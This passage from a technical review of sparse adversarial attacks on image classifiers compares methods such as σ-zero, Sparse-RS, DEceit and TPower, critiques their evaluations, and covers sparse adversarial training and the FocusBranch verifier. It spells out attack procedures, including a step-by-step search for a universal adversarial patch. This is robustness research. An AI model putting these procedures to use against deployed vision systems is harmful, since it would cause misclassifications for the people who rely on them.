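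The table shows one network per dataset. M2 and C1 are adversarially trained, and I1 is an ordinary ResNet-18. The VFGA attack could find one-pixel perturbations where Sparse-RS had to change all $k$ pixels.

| Network | Attack | Median values changed | Robust error, at most 24 values | Seconds per image | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2, MNIST | VFGA | 57 | 5.0% | 0.05 | 0.2 GB |
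| | FMN | 24 | 50.7% | 0.22 | 0.04 GB |
| | BBadv | 89 | 29.2% | 0.71 | 0.07 GB |
| | σ-zero | 9 | 98.0% | 0.31 | 0.04 GB |
| C1, CIFAR-10 | VFGA | 24 | 51.1% | 0.59 | 11.7 GB |
| | FMN | 26 | 48.9% | 0.59 | 1.3 GB |
| | BBadv | 16 | 66.0% | 4.68 | 1.6 GB |
| | σ-zero | 11 | 76.5% | 0.73 | 1.5 GB |
| I1, ImageNet | VFGA | 14 | 57.9% | 1.22 | over 40 GB |
| | FMN | 12 | 62.6% | 0.73 | 0.7 GB |
| | BBadv | 7 | 77.5% | 231.67 | 0.7 GB |
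| | σ-zero | 5 | 82.6% | 1.18 | 0.8 GB |

On I1, σ-zero was almost 200 times faster than BBadv and changed two fewer values. FMN was somewhat faster than σ-zero but changed more than twice as many values. VFGA stops early and averaged only 780 to 1,330 queries on these three networks, but its memory use grows quickly with image size.

BBadv came closer to σ-zero on two CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ1 perturbations, changing a median of 34 values on one and 22 on the other, compared with 32 and 20 for σ-zero. With only 100 steps, BBadv found sparser perturbations than σ-zero on both networks, with medians of 37 and 23 compared with 43 and 25. When the number of changed values had no limit, σ-zero fooled every network on every image after 100 steps. Under the same conditions, FMN fooled I1 on only 68.1% of images. σ-zero's clearest advantage over BBadv is therefore its speed, while its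 clearest advantage over FMN is that its perturbations are smaller and more reliable.

### SparseFool's unexpectedly poor results

In the same tests, SparseFool changed a median of 3,072 values on C1, which is every value in the image. Modas and colleagues had reported medians of 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and a fooling rate of 100%.

Adversarial training explains at most part of this gap, because SparseFool did just as badly on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Its robust error there was 11.2% with at most 50 changed values, and the network misclassified about 5% of images even before the attack. Counting pixels rather than colour values can't explain the gap either, because thirteen pixels hold 39 colour values, which is within the limit of 50.

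Zhong and Liu's experiments suggest that the implementation was faulty. They cut each SparseFool perturbation to 20 pixels after the attack, which should weaken it, but the trimmed perturbations still lowered an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.9% to 17.5%. SparseFool also changes one colour value at a time and stops at the decision boundary, so a median of 3,072 is implausible for a correct version. Later attacks do find sparser perturbations than SparseFool, but the comparison by Cinà and colleagues probably exaggerates the difference.

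### Sparse-RS with 2,000 and 10,000 queries

Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with fixed-budget attacks, letting σ-zero stop as soon as its perturbation was within the limit. On I1, with at most 100 values changed, σ-zero reached a robust error of 99.7%, compared with 89.3% for Sparse-RS. This reverses the earlier result that Sparse-RS beat the white-box attacks, but Sparse-RS had only 2,000 queries here, compared with 10,000 in its own paper.

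In a second test, every attack had a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives robust errors for both limits. C1 and I2 are adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, and C3 against ℓ1 perturbations.

| Network and limit | σ-zero, 2,000 queries | Sparse-RS, 2,000 queries | σ-zero, 10,000 queries | Sparse-RS, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2 (MNIST), 24 values | 98.1% | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
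| C1 (CIFAR-10), 24 values | 77.1% | 72.5% | 80.9% | 82.9% |
| C1 (CIFAR-10), 50 values | 95.3% | 86.6% | 96.8% | 94.8% |
| C3 (CIFAR-10), 50 values | 73.0% | 45.7% | 76.0% | 58.3% |
| I1 (ImageNet), 100 values | 99.7% | 89.3% | 100% | 94.2% |
| I2 (ImageNet), 100 values | 94.7% | 81.1% | 94.6% | 85.1% |

The larger limit narrowed the gap on I1 from 10.4 to 5.8 percentage points. On an adversarially trained vision transformer, σ-zero led by almost 29 points even with 10,000 queries. But Sparse-RS moved ahead on C1 with 24 values when given the extra queries, and it led on M2 under both limits. In their summary, Cinà and colleagues mention only one network, C4, on which another attack did better at 2,000 queries, overlooking their own result for M2.

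Random search seems to do best when the image is small and the attack may change only a few values, because there are fewer combinations to try. Zhong and Liu found a similar pattern when they tested Sparse-PGD with limits on the number of pixels changed. With a small limit, the random search Sparse-RS was slightly stronger against a network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations, while Sparse-PGD was clearly stronger on ImageNet-100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes. But Sparse-RS was stronger against networks trained with Sparse-PGD, even on ImageNet-100.

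σ-zero also used less computation on average than the limits suggest, because it stops early. With a limit of 100 values on I1 and at most 2,000 queries, it took 190 queries and 0.06 seconds per image, compared with 390 queries and 0.32 seconds for Sparse-RS.

### AttackBench: a common budget and a common scale

Papers on new attacks often give each attack a different amount of computation and report success at different perturbation limits. *AttackBench* tries to correct both problems. It counts every forward and backward pass through the network and stops the attack after 2,000 passes in total. It then takes the best adversarial image the attack found, even if the attack's own code would have returned a later, worse one. A fixed-budget attack must use the same 2,000 passes to find the smallest limit at which it succeeds.

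To compare attacks over all limits at once, the benchmark plots the accuracy that remains against the size of the perturbation. A stronger attack has a smaller area $A$ under this curve. The reference is an imaginary best attack that uses, for each image, the smallest perturbation any tested attack found. If the network's clean accuracy is $\rho$ and the reference attack reduces it to zero at size $\varepsilon_0$, an attack's optimality is

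$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{reference}}}.$$

For a network with 90% accuracy and $\varepsilon_0 = 100$, $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is 90. If the reference has an area of 20 and the attack has an area of 27, the attack's optimality is $63/70$, or 90%. The final score is the attack's average optimality over several networks.

In the ℓ0 ranking for CIFAR-10, σ-zero scored 98.4%, FMN 85.3%, VFGA 80.2%, PGD0 66.7% and PDPGD 39.3%. On ImageNet, σ-zero scored 99.8% and FMN again came second. VFGA fell to 71.2%, partly because it succeeded on only 63.6% of images, and PGD0 fell to 39.2%.

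σ-zero's score of 99.8% means only that the other attacks rarely found anything sparser, because the reference includes σ-zero's own results. It doesn't measure how close σ-zero comes to the smallest possible perturbation. The ℓ0 ranking also covers just six implementations of five attacks. It leaves out BBadv, the closest rival in the tests by Cinà and colleagues, and Sparse-RS, since the benchmark accepts only gradient-based attacks. Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD0 also get fewer passes at each limit because the benchmark has to search over limits. Several people worked on both the benchmark and σ-zero, but the code is public, so others can repeat the ranking.

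The benchmark also gives good reason to suspect a faulty implementation when a known attack does badly. The original BB code crashes if it can't find a misclassified starting point for every image in a batch, and the Foolbox library's ℓ0 version of FMN crashes during its projection. Other faults only lower the score. In an ℓ1 test on CIFAR-10, the APGD attack scored 90.9% with its original code and about 26% with another library's version, which restarted the attack five times by default and used up its passes before trying smaller perturbations.

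### Sparse-AutoAttack and networks trained to resist

Because gradient-based attacks and random search fail on different images, Zhong and Liu combined them in Sparse-AutoAttack. It runs Sparse-PGD with the unprojected gradient, then Sparse-PGD with the sparse gradient, then Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 iterations. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool.

Zhong and Liu also used Sparse-PGD for adversarial training. This requires a new attack on every training image each time the network sees it, so the attack has to work in about 20 iterations. Sparse-RS is nearly useless with so few. During training, they picked one of the two gradients at random for each batch and let the attack change more pixels than it could in the test. They trained one network, sAT, on attacked images alone. Another, sTRADES, used the TRADES method, which also penalises differences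 between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

The table shows the remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each attack could change 20 pixels. For each network, the Sparse-PGD column gives the result from the stronger of the attack's two versions.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
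| Against ℓ∞ (PORT) | 84.6% | 21.4% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Against ℓ2 (PORT) | 89.8% | 17.2% | 5.8% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| Against ℓ1 (APGD) | 80.7% | 39.8% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| Against PGD0 | 77.5% | 56.0% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| sAT | 84.5% | 78.0% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 86.1% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

Training against dense perturbations gives little protection from attacks that change 20 pixels. Training against ℓ1 perturbations protects somewhat better. sTRADES protects far better and loses only four percentage points of clean accuracy.

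The results also show that a single attack can overstate a network's robustness. The network trained against PGD0 has an accuracy of 56.0% under PGD0 but only 2.4% under the combined attack. Similarly, sAT has an accuracy of 75.3% under Sparse-PGD but 36.2% under Sparse-RS. Zhong and Liu attribute this to masked gradients, which they suspect arise because the set of sparse perturbations is not convex. Training seems to make the networks more robust, but also to make their gradients less useful to the attacker.

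The 61.7% accuracy of sTRADES under the combined attack is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy under the best possible 20-pixel attack. Nearly all of the drop below 81.7% comes from Sparse-RS, and Zhong and Liu report that its results were still improving after 10,000 iterations. The full evaluation already takes 148 minutes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on sTRADES.

Sparse adversarial training also worked on larger images. With 200 changed pixels on ImageNet-100, Sparse-AutoAttack reduced an ordinary ResNet-34's accuracy from 83.0% to zero, while a network trained with Sparse-PGD kept an accuracy of 61.2%. On a traffic-sign dataset, 600 changed pixels reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0.3%, while the adversarially trained network kept 85.4%. Each test used only 500 images, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

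### Groups of pixels and limits on each change

Some attacks count groups of pixels instead of single pixels. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* describes a mode for this, and Zhong and Liu extended Sparse-PGD to rows, patches and arbitrary shapes. The extended attack scores possible positions for the shape, not individual pixels. Selecting one position for a 3×3 patch sets nine entries of the pixel mask to 1, and the position's gradient is the sum of those entries' gradients.

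Protection against scattered pixel changes did not extend well to groups of pixels. sTRADES kept 61.7% accuracy when an attacker changed 20 pixels anywhere in the image, but only 26.7% when the attacker changed a single 5×5 patch. Training against such patches raised accuracy under the patch attack to 55.9%. A defender would therefore have to know in advance which shapes the attacker might use.

Zhong and Liu also limited how much each colour value could change. On an ordinary ImageNet-100 network, changing a circle of 208 pixels by at most 8 of 255 levels reduced accuracy to 44.2%. Raising the limit to 64 levels reduced accuracy to 8.8%. With the 8-level limit, a letter "A" of 1,747 pixels reduced accuracy to 2.0%, so a larger area can make up for smaller changes.

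In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) studied the same trade-off for attacks with a limit on the total change. This ℓ1 limit allows a few large changes or many small ones. They also capped the change to each colour value and looked for the lowest cap at which an attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate.

The tests covered three attacks on six combinations of dataset and ordinarily trained network. In all 18 cases, a cap of 32 levels or lower was enough, and in some a cap of 2 was enough. At the selected caps, the median attack kept 97% of its original success rate while its largest change fell by 80%. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, APGD succeeded on 89.0% of images without a cap and on 85.0% with a cap of 4 levels.

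These low caps rule out perturbations that are sparse in the ℓ0 sense. The CIFAR-10 experiments used an ℓ1 limit of 4, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Without a cap, an attacker can reach this limit by changing four values from 0 to 1. With a cap of 32 levels, reaching it requires changing at least 32 values, and with a cap of 2 levels, at least 510. An attack can therefore succeed under an ℓ1 limit without relying on a few large changes, so its success rate is weak evidence of how many pixels an attacker would need to change.

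Shirian and colleagues enforced the cap at every step of the attack. Clipping only the finished perturbation lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points, because the attack could no longer make up for the clipped amount elsewhere in the image. Modas and colleagues had found the same problem when they clipped ℓ1-DeepFool's perturbations to the valid range.

On two of the ImageNet and CIFAR-100 networks, APGD succeeded slightly more often with a cap than without one. A cap only removes possible perturbations, so the uncapped attack must have missed some that would have succeeded. Results were less consistent on adversarially trained networks, and no single cap worked for all of them.

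### Proving that no few-pixel attack exists

A failed attack does not prove that a network is safe. A verifier tries to prove that no change to at most $k$ pixels can alter the label of a given image. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the size of this task with $k=5$ on a 28×28 image, which has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels.

Their verifier, FocusBranch, avoids checking every set of $k$ pixels by finding a linear lower bound on the network's margin over the allowed images. Changing a pixel lowers this bound by an amount that does not depend on the other pixels, so the worst $k$ pixels are easy to find. If the bound stays positive when those pixels change, the margin is also positive and no attack exists.

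Suppose this lower bound is 1.0 for the original image, and that five pixels can lower it by at most 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. Changing any two of them leaves the bound at 0.1 or higher, so no two-pixel attack exists. Changing the first three could lower it to −0.2, but this doesn't prove that a three-pixel attack exists, since the true margin may be higher than the bound.

FocusBranch then splits the problem into parts, each defined by a focus set of pixels and a level $l$, with at most $k-l$ changed pixels allowed outside the focus set. If the focus set is the last two pixels in the example, with $k=3$ and $l=1$, at most two of the first three pixels can change. The worst case then lowers the bound by $0.5+0.4+0.05=0.95$ and leaves it positive. The only case left is a change to all of the first three pixels. Limiting the allowed images also lets the verifier compute a tighter linear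 bound for each part.

If a part remains undecided, FocusBranch splits it again, either by fixing another changed pixel or by dividing the focus set into smaller, overlapping sets that together cover every case. When a part can't be split further, an exact solver either proves it safe or returns an adversarial image. Before it starts, the verifier tests a sample of parts and chooses the splitting method with the shortest estimated running time.

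Deng and colleagues tested the verifier FocusBranch on 13 networks, using images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. With at most five pixels changed, it proved 87.2% of the candidate cases safe on fully connected networks, taking 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% on convolutional networks, taking 151 seconds. The strongest earlier verifier proved 42.5% and 61.4% safe, respectively.

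An attack and a verifier can together bracket the smallest successful perturbation. If an attack succeeds with eight pixels and a verifier rules out success with five, the minimum is between six and eight. But the experiments used only ten CIFAR-10 images. A 224×224 image has about $2.6\times10^{21}$ sets of five pixels, roughly a billion times as many as an MNIST digit.

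## Sparse universal perturbations, 2017–2026

The methods in this section optimise a single sparse perturbation over many images from the start, because the theory of dense universal perturbations does not guarantee that sparse ones exist, and adding up perturbations computed separately for each image does not reliably produce one.

### Why per-image attacks do not add up

In its original tests on four ImageNet networks, SparseFool's median perturbation changed an average of 0.21% of the pixels, or about 105 of the 50,176 in a 224×224 image. If an attacker added up the perturbations for 100 images and no two shared a pixel, the sum would change about 10,500 pixels, or 21% of the image. If the positions were random, some would overlap and the sum would change about 9,500 pixels. With 1,000 images and random positions, it would change 88% of the image.

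Real perturbations may overlap more than random ones, since SparseFool often changes pixels around an animal's head. They may also contain more pixels. *A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability* (Ghosh, Mullick and colleagues, 2020) reports that SparseFool changed an average of 7,024 pixels on Inception v3, while Modas and colleagues reported a median of about 125 for that network. This gap is large enough to suggest a difference in settings or code, even though an average can be well above a median.

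The attacker could trim the summed perturbation to a budget, such as 5% of the image's pixels, but this can undo the attack. About 2,500 of the 10,500 perturbed pixels would remain, or roughly 25 of the 105 needed for each image. SparseFool stops as soon as the label changes, so removing even a few pixels may restore the original label. The remaining pixels from the other 99 images may push the score in either direction.

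A better choice of pixels may be missing from the sum. Suppose each pixel can change by at most 1, and an image's label changes once its score has fallen by 3. The table shows how far the score falls per unit of change.

| Image | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 3 |

SparseFool would change pixel 1 by 0.75 for image A and pixel 2 by 0.75 for image B. If the attacker may change only one pixel, they can keep only one of these changes, and the attack fails on the other image. Changing pixel 3 by 1 fools the classifier on both images, but neither per-image perturbation includes pixel 3 because it is the second-best choice for each image.

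The dense algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also combines per-image steps, projecting the combined perturbation back to the norm limit after each step. Under an ℓ0 limit, the projection would keep the $k$ largest changes and delete the rest. Once $k$ pixels had been changed, it would either delete a new image's changes immediately or keep them by deleting changes needed for an earlier image. Ghosh and colleagues state that SparseFool cannot be directly extended to universal attacks, though they do not test an extension.

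### Adding to a pixel or replacing it

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* lets each changed pixel take any value in the valid range. For a single known image, replacing a pixel's value is the same as adding a perturbation, because the attacker can add whatever difference produces the desired value. The two are different attacks when the perturbation is universal.

A colour value might be 50 in one image and 230 in another. Adding 100 raises the first to 150, but the second is clipped at 255 and rises by only 25. Addition therefore changes the value in the same direction in every image, though clipping can remove much of the change. Replacing both values with 150 gives the same final colour, but it raises the first by 100 and lowers the second by 80.

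The difference disappears when the added amount covers the full range of colour values. Adding 255 to any value and clipping the result gives 255, and subtracting 255 gives 0. An additive attack of this size therefore replaces each value it changes with one of the two extremes, much as Sparse-RS does when it gives pixels corner colours.

### Patches and frames with a fixed shape

Patch and frame attacks fix the shape of the changed region, so they do not need to search for scattered positions. A patch replaces a small square of the image, and a frame replaces a strip along its border. According to Croce and colleagues, Brown and colleagues introduced adversarial patches in 2017 and computed universal ones on substitute models. Karmon and colleagues optimised a patch directly for the target network in 2018, and Zajac and colleagues used gradient descent to compute universal frames in 2019.

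A fixed shape simplifies the search but uses pixels less efficiently. In per-image tests on VGG, Sparse-RS succeeded on 97.6% of images by changing 50 scattered pixels. Patch-RS, a version of Sparse-RS, succeeded on 87.8% with a 20×20 patch (400 pixels), even though it could optimize the patch's position and contents for each image.

Croce and colleagues then used Patch-RS for a harder task, a universal patch that makes the classifier return one chosen label wherever the patch lies in the image. The patch measures 50×50 pixels and covers 5.0% of a 224×224 image. The attacker sees only scores, and the search works as follows:

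1. Fill the patch with randomly placed squares in corner colours. Draw 30 training images and a random position for the patch in each.
2. Recolour a random square within the patch, query all 30 images, and add up a loss that falls as the target class becomes more probable.
3. Keep the new colour if the total loss has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
4. After 10,000 such steps, draw 30 new images and new positions, then continue with the same patch.

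The squares shrink as the search continues, and the last steps change one colour value at a time. Replacing the images and positions keeps the patch from working only on the first batch.

The attack runs for 100,000 steps and evaluates 30 images at each step, so it makes about 3 million queries by the usual definition. Croce and colleagues describe this budget as 100,000 queries. The attack uses at most 300 different training images.

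The table shows how often the classifier returned the target label on new images, averaged over ten target classes. The frames are six pixels wide and cover 10.4% of the image. One variant of the search uses updates from Square Attack, a random search for dense perturbations.

| Method | Access | Patch, VGG | Patch, ResNet-50 | Frame, VGG | Frame, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the target itself | white-box | 99.6% | 94.9% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
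| Patch-RS or Frame-RS | scores | 70.8% | 30.4% | 55.5% | 65.3% |
| Square Attack updates | scores | 72.9% | 29.6% | 43.0% | 63.6% |
| PGD, estimated gradients | scores | 35.1% | 15.5% | 22.7% | 52.4% |
| PGD on the other network | transfer | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Random search again did better than gradient descent with estimated gradients, but exact gradients were far better than either. The white-box attack used 200 training images and 1,000 steps, or 200,000 image gradients, and reached nearly every target. Its patches and frames almost never worked on the other network.

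Success rates vary widely around these averages, depending on the target class. Patch-RS made ResNet-50 classify 92.5% of images as "digital clock" but none as "colobus", a kind of monkey. On VGG, it got 80.1% of images classified as "colobus". Success also depends on chance. For "polecat" on VGG, the success rate averaged 47% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. An attacker who can choose an easy target class and repeat the search would therefore do much better than the average.

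### An evolutionary attack that needs only labels

Patches and frames are sparse, but their pixels must form a set shape. DEceit, an attack by Ghosh and colleagues, instead changes scattered pixels anywhere in the image and needs only the predicted label. They describe it as the first attempt at a universal attack that limits the number of changed pixels and uses only black-box feedback.

Like the one-pixel attack, DEceit uses differential evolution and represents each changed pixel with five numbers. It applies each candidate perturbation to thousands of images and counts how many labels change. An attacker who sees only labels can use this count to compare candidates, because a slightly better perturbation fools a few more images, whereas a single image shows only whether its own label changed.

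The search keeps 50 candidates and runs for 50 generations. For each candidate, DEceit combines three others into a trial by the same formula as the one-pixel attack, then averages the trial with the current candidate. The result replaces the current candidate if it changes at least as many labels. DEceit sets the factor $F$ to 0.5 or 2 at random, rather than fixing it at 0.5, so the search mixes short and long steps. Each step starts from either a random candidate or the best one so far, and DEceit switches between the two whenever a trial fails.

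Suppose a pixel lies in row 80 of the current candidate and in rows 100, 130 and 120 of the other three. With $F=0.5$, the trial row is $100+0.5\,(130-120)=105$, and the average of the current and trial rows is 92.5, which the attack rounds up to 93. With $F=2$, the trial row is 120 and the average is 100. If a position or colour change leaves its allowed range, DEceit draws a new one at random.

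Each evaluation uses 20,000 images from the ImageNet training set, so evaluating the 50 initial candidates and 2,500 trials takes about 51 million queries. Ghosh and colleagues tested the finished perturbations on 50,000 other images and reported the median of 11 runs. They allowed larger colour changes when fewer pixels could change.

| Pixels changed | Largest change (levels) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | GoogLeNet |
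|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 128 | 46.8% | 44.2% | 44.4% |
| 100 | 30 | 56.2% | 52.9% | 54.6% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 62.1% | 53.1% | 57.7% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 65.7% | 59.6% | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 69.0% | 63.3% | 66.9% |
| 50,176 | 10 | 84.0% | 83.0% | 85.0% |

These fooling rates, if they are right, are extraordinary for so few pixels. Ten fixed pixels would change the label of nearly half of all images without using the full colour range. By comparison, about 90 random pixels at extreme values fooled VGG-16 on only 18.2% of images in the SparseFool experiments. The search is also small for such a difficult problem. When all pixels are included, it must set 250,880 numbers but tries only 2,550 perturbations.

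The defence tests add to the doubt. A median filter replaces each value with the median of its neighbourhood, so it should erase an isolated pixel almost completely. Yet it reduced the fooling rate of the ten-pixel perturbation on VGG-16 only from 46.8% to 37.2%. Either the ten pixels were clustered, or much of the remaining 37.2% had another cause, such as the filter changing labels. Ghosh and colleagues do not report how many labels the filter changes on clean images.

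Another possible cause is how they counted. They define the fooling rate as the share of changed predictions, which would be zero without an attack. But they also argue that no defence fully works because the fooling rate stays above the classifier's ordinary error rate. This comparison makes sense only if the rate counts all wrong labels, including those that were wrong before the attack. VGG-16 misclassifies about 28% of ImageNet images, so in that case changing ten pixels would have added about 19 percentage points.

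As a control, Ghosh and colleagues tested random perturbations of 200 pixels, with the same limit of 128 levels, and report that DEceit's ten-pixel perturbations still fooled more images. This supports the claim that the search finds something useful, but they show the rates only in a chart. They have no such control for the perturbations with 1,000 or more pixels, where a random choice might already fool many images.

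### The dense singular-vector attack

An attacker with access to gradients can search for a universal perturbation much more directly. In 2018 Khrulkov and Oseledets proposed a dense attack that disturbs one of the network's hidden layers instead of its final scores. A large disturbance there tends to carry through the later layers and change the label. Zhang and colleagues report in their survey that the attack can fool the network on more than 60% of ImageNet validation images with a perturbation computed from only 64 images.

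Let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian at image $x$, here with the hidden layer's values in place of the class scores. A small perturbation $v$ changes the layer by about $J(x)v$. The attack looks for the $v$ that produces the largest total change over a batch of images:

$$\max_v \sum_x \|J(x)\,v\|_q^q \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|v\|_p = 1.$$

For $p=q=2$, the solution is the leading singular vector of all the Jacobians stacked into one matrix $J$, which is the direction $J$ stretches most. Power iteration finds it by multiplying a random vector by $J$ and then by $J^\top$, rescaling, and repeating. If $J$ stretches one singular direction by 3 and another by 2, each round multiplies the vector's components along them by 9 and 4, before rescaling. After five rounds, the first component has grown about 58 times as much as the second.

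A full Jacobian is too large to store, but the attack needs only its products with vectors, which it can compute without building the matrix. The method also works for other values of $p$ and $q$, with an extra operation between the multiplications.

The objective does not use labels or the decision boundary. Like the theorem for flat boundaries, it does not determine the sign of $v$, because it has the same value at $v$ and $-v$.

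### Keeping only the largest entries

Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, add the condition that $v$ has at most $k$ non-zero entries. This makes the problem NP-hard in general, so they use truncated power iteration, which deletes all but the $k$ largest entries in every round. Their white-box attack, TPower, updates the perturbation by

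$$v \leftarrow T_k\Big[\sum_x J(x)^\top \psi_q\big(J(x)\,v\big)\Big], \qquad \psi_q(y) = \mathrm{sign}(y)\,|y|^{q-1},$$

where $T_k$ is the truncation. It then rescales $v$ to satisfy the norm limit.

They fix $p=\infty$, and $q=1$ gave the best fooling rate on all nine networks in their main comparison. With these values, each round is simple:

1. Compute how $v$ changes the hidden layer for each image, and keep only the signs of these changes.
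2. Multiply the signs by $J(x)^\top$ and add up the results over all images. This gives each colour value a number whose size measures how much the value can add to the total change.
3. Keep the $k$ largest numbers, ignoring their signs, and set the others to zero.
4. Replace each remaining number with 1 or −1, according to its sign.

For a fixed $k$, no round can reduce the objective in this linear model, because step 1 finds the best signs for the current perturbation and the other steps find the best perturbation for those signs. The search can still get stuck in a poor solution, so TPower starts with a larger $k$ and reduces it gradually.

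A small example shows why this helps. Take one image with three colour values and a hidden layer of two units:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & -2 \\ -3 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Changing only the first value by 1 changes the layer by $4+3=7$ in total, while changing only the second or only the third by 1 changes it by 4. The first value is therefore the best choice for $k=1$.

The attack starts with $v=(1,1,1)$. The layer changes by $(4,1)$, so both signs are positive, and step 2 gives $(1,4,0)$. If the attack sets $k=1$ at once, it keeps only the second value. The next round gives $(1,4,0)$ again, so the attack stays there with a total change of 4. If it first sets $k=2$, it keeps the first two values. The layer then changes by $(6,-1)$, the second sign flips, and step 2 gives $(7,0,-4)$. Setting $k=1$ now keeps only the first value, with a total change of 7.

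After step 4, every changed entry is 1 or −1 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. Kuvshinova and colleagues apply the perturbation at this full size and clip the image, so every changed colour value becomes 0 or 1. This makes it a replacement attack, although its objective is designed for small additive changes. The objective also does not account for the fact that raising a value already near 1 has little effect. Its linear model is used to pick pixels but does not accurately predict the effect of changing them.

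### Fooling rates with 5% of the pixels

Kuvshinova and colleagues computed each perturbation from 256 randomly chosen ImageNet validation images. They used 5,000 others to choose the hidden layer, $q$ and a patch size, and tested the attack on the rest. With a patch size of 4, the attack selects 4×4 blocks instead of single entries.

They set $k$ so that 5% of the pixels change, which gives 2,509 entries for a 224×224 image. The algorithm appears to count colour values rather than pixels, because its starting budget is proportional to the number of colour channels. If so, at most 5% of the pixels change. The table compares TPower with the dense singular-vector attack, which could change each colour value by at most 10 of 255 levels.

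| Network | Patch size | TPower | Dense singular-vector attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4 | 94.8% | 35.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 4 | 94.6% | 50.1% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 4 | 94.4% | 36.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 1 | 89.1% | 34.3% |
| Inception v3 | 1 | 85.0% | 27.9% |
| ViT (transformer) | 1 | 52.5% | 26.0% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 1 | 43.4% | 31.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1 | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 1 | 15.2% | 13.5% |

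The attack worked very well on the ResNets, but on the EfficientNets it was hardly better than the dense attack. Scattered single entries usually did at least as well as blocks. On ViT, switching from single entries to 4×4 blocks lowered the fooling rate from 52.5% to 15.4%. On the ResNets, using single entries instead of blocks lowered the fooling rate by about five percentage points at most.

ViT cuts the image into fixed squares before processing it, and the changed pixels formed a nearly regular grid along the borders between these squares. Attacks on early layers generally worked best, which is consistent with the idea that a disturbance grows as it passes through the network.

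### Does the sparse attack beat dense ones?

Kuvshinova and colleagues found that TPower beat three dense attacks on nearly every network they tested, and concluded that it is significantly superior to dense attacks. But their tests allowed TPower to change a colour value across the full range, 25.5 times as far as the dense attacks could.

No single measure makes the two limits equal. If $k$ counts colour values, 2,509 changes of 255 levels have an ℓ2 norm of about 12,800 before clipping, while changing all 150,528 values by 10 levels gives about 3,900. The sparse perturbation can therefore be more than three times as large as the dense one by ℓ2 norm, but it is less than half as large by ℓ1 norm. The result shows that a few large changes can do more damage than many faint ones, but it does not show that sparsity itself makes an attack stronger.

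The dense methods in the comparison were also weak. The best of them fooled 35.9% of images on ResNet-152. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the original dense algorithm of 2016 fooled 84.0% on the same architecture and the best later method fooled 90.2%, both close to TPower's 94.8%. The survey describes a limit of 10 levels as the usual choice.

Part of the difference comes from the data the attacks use. Kuvshinova and colleagues note that one of their dense methods, based on stochastic gradient descent, needs more than 256 images to work well. But the survey lists a dense attack that used images from COCO instead of ImageNet and still fooled ResNet-152 on 79.9% of images. TPower needs few images, but its advantage over dense attacks in general is small or uncertain.

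In a more informative test from the 2024 paper, Kuvshinova and colleagues reduced $k$ until TPower fooled about as many images as the dense singular-vector attack.

| Network | Pixels needed | Approximate fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.27% (135) | 36% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.37% (186) | 50% |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.50% (251) | 34% |
| Inception v3 | 0.56% (501) | 28% |

Changing a fixed set of 186 pixels made ResNet-101 misclassify about half of all images. SparseFool made it misclassify every image with a median of 115 pixels, but selected new pixels for each one. For about half of the images, one well-chosen set can therefore replace individual sets, though it uses about 60% more pixels.

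### The missing comparison with random pixels

Kuvshinova and colleagues do not test the same number and size of changes at randomly chosen pixels, so it is unclear how much of a fooling rate of 94.8% comes from the choice of pixels. Setting 5% of an image's pixels to extreme values is heavy noise, and some classifiers may fail on it wherever the pixels lie.

The random control from the SparseFool experiments provides some evidence on whether optimisation matters at smaller budgets. On ResNet-101, about 115 random pixels fooled 13.2% of images, while TPower fooled about 50% with 186 pixels. The extra 71 pixels are unlikely to explain the whole difference, so the optimisation probably matters there. The evidence is weaker for Inception v3, where 125 random pixels fooled 9.6% of images and TPower fooled 28% with four times as many pixels.

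The transfer results at 5% suggest that the noise itself matters a good deal. The rows of the next table show the network used to compute the perturbation, and the columns show the network under attack.

| Computed on | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-161 | Inception v3 | ViT | EfficientNet-B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 94.6% | 89.1% | 85.0% | 52.5% | 15.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 97.0% | 84.4% | 60.4% | 29.6% | 10.2% |
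| Inception v3 | 98.0% | 93.9% | – | 58.3% | 14.7% |
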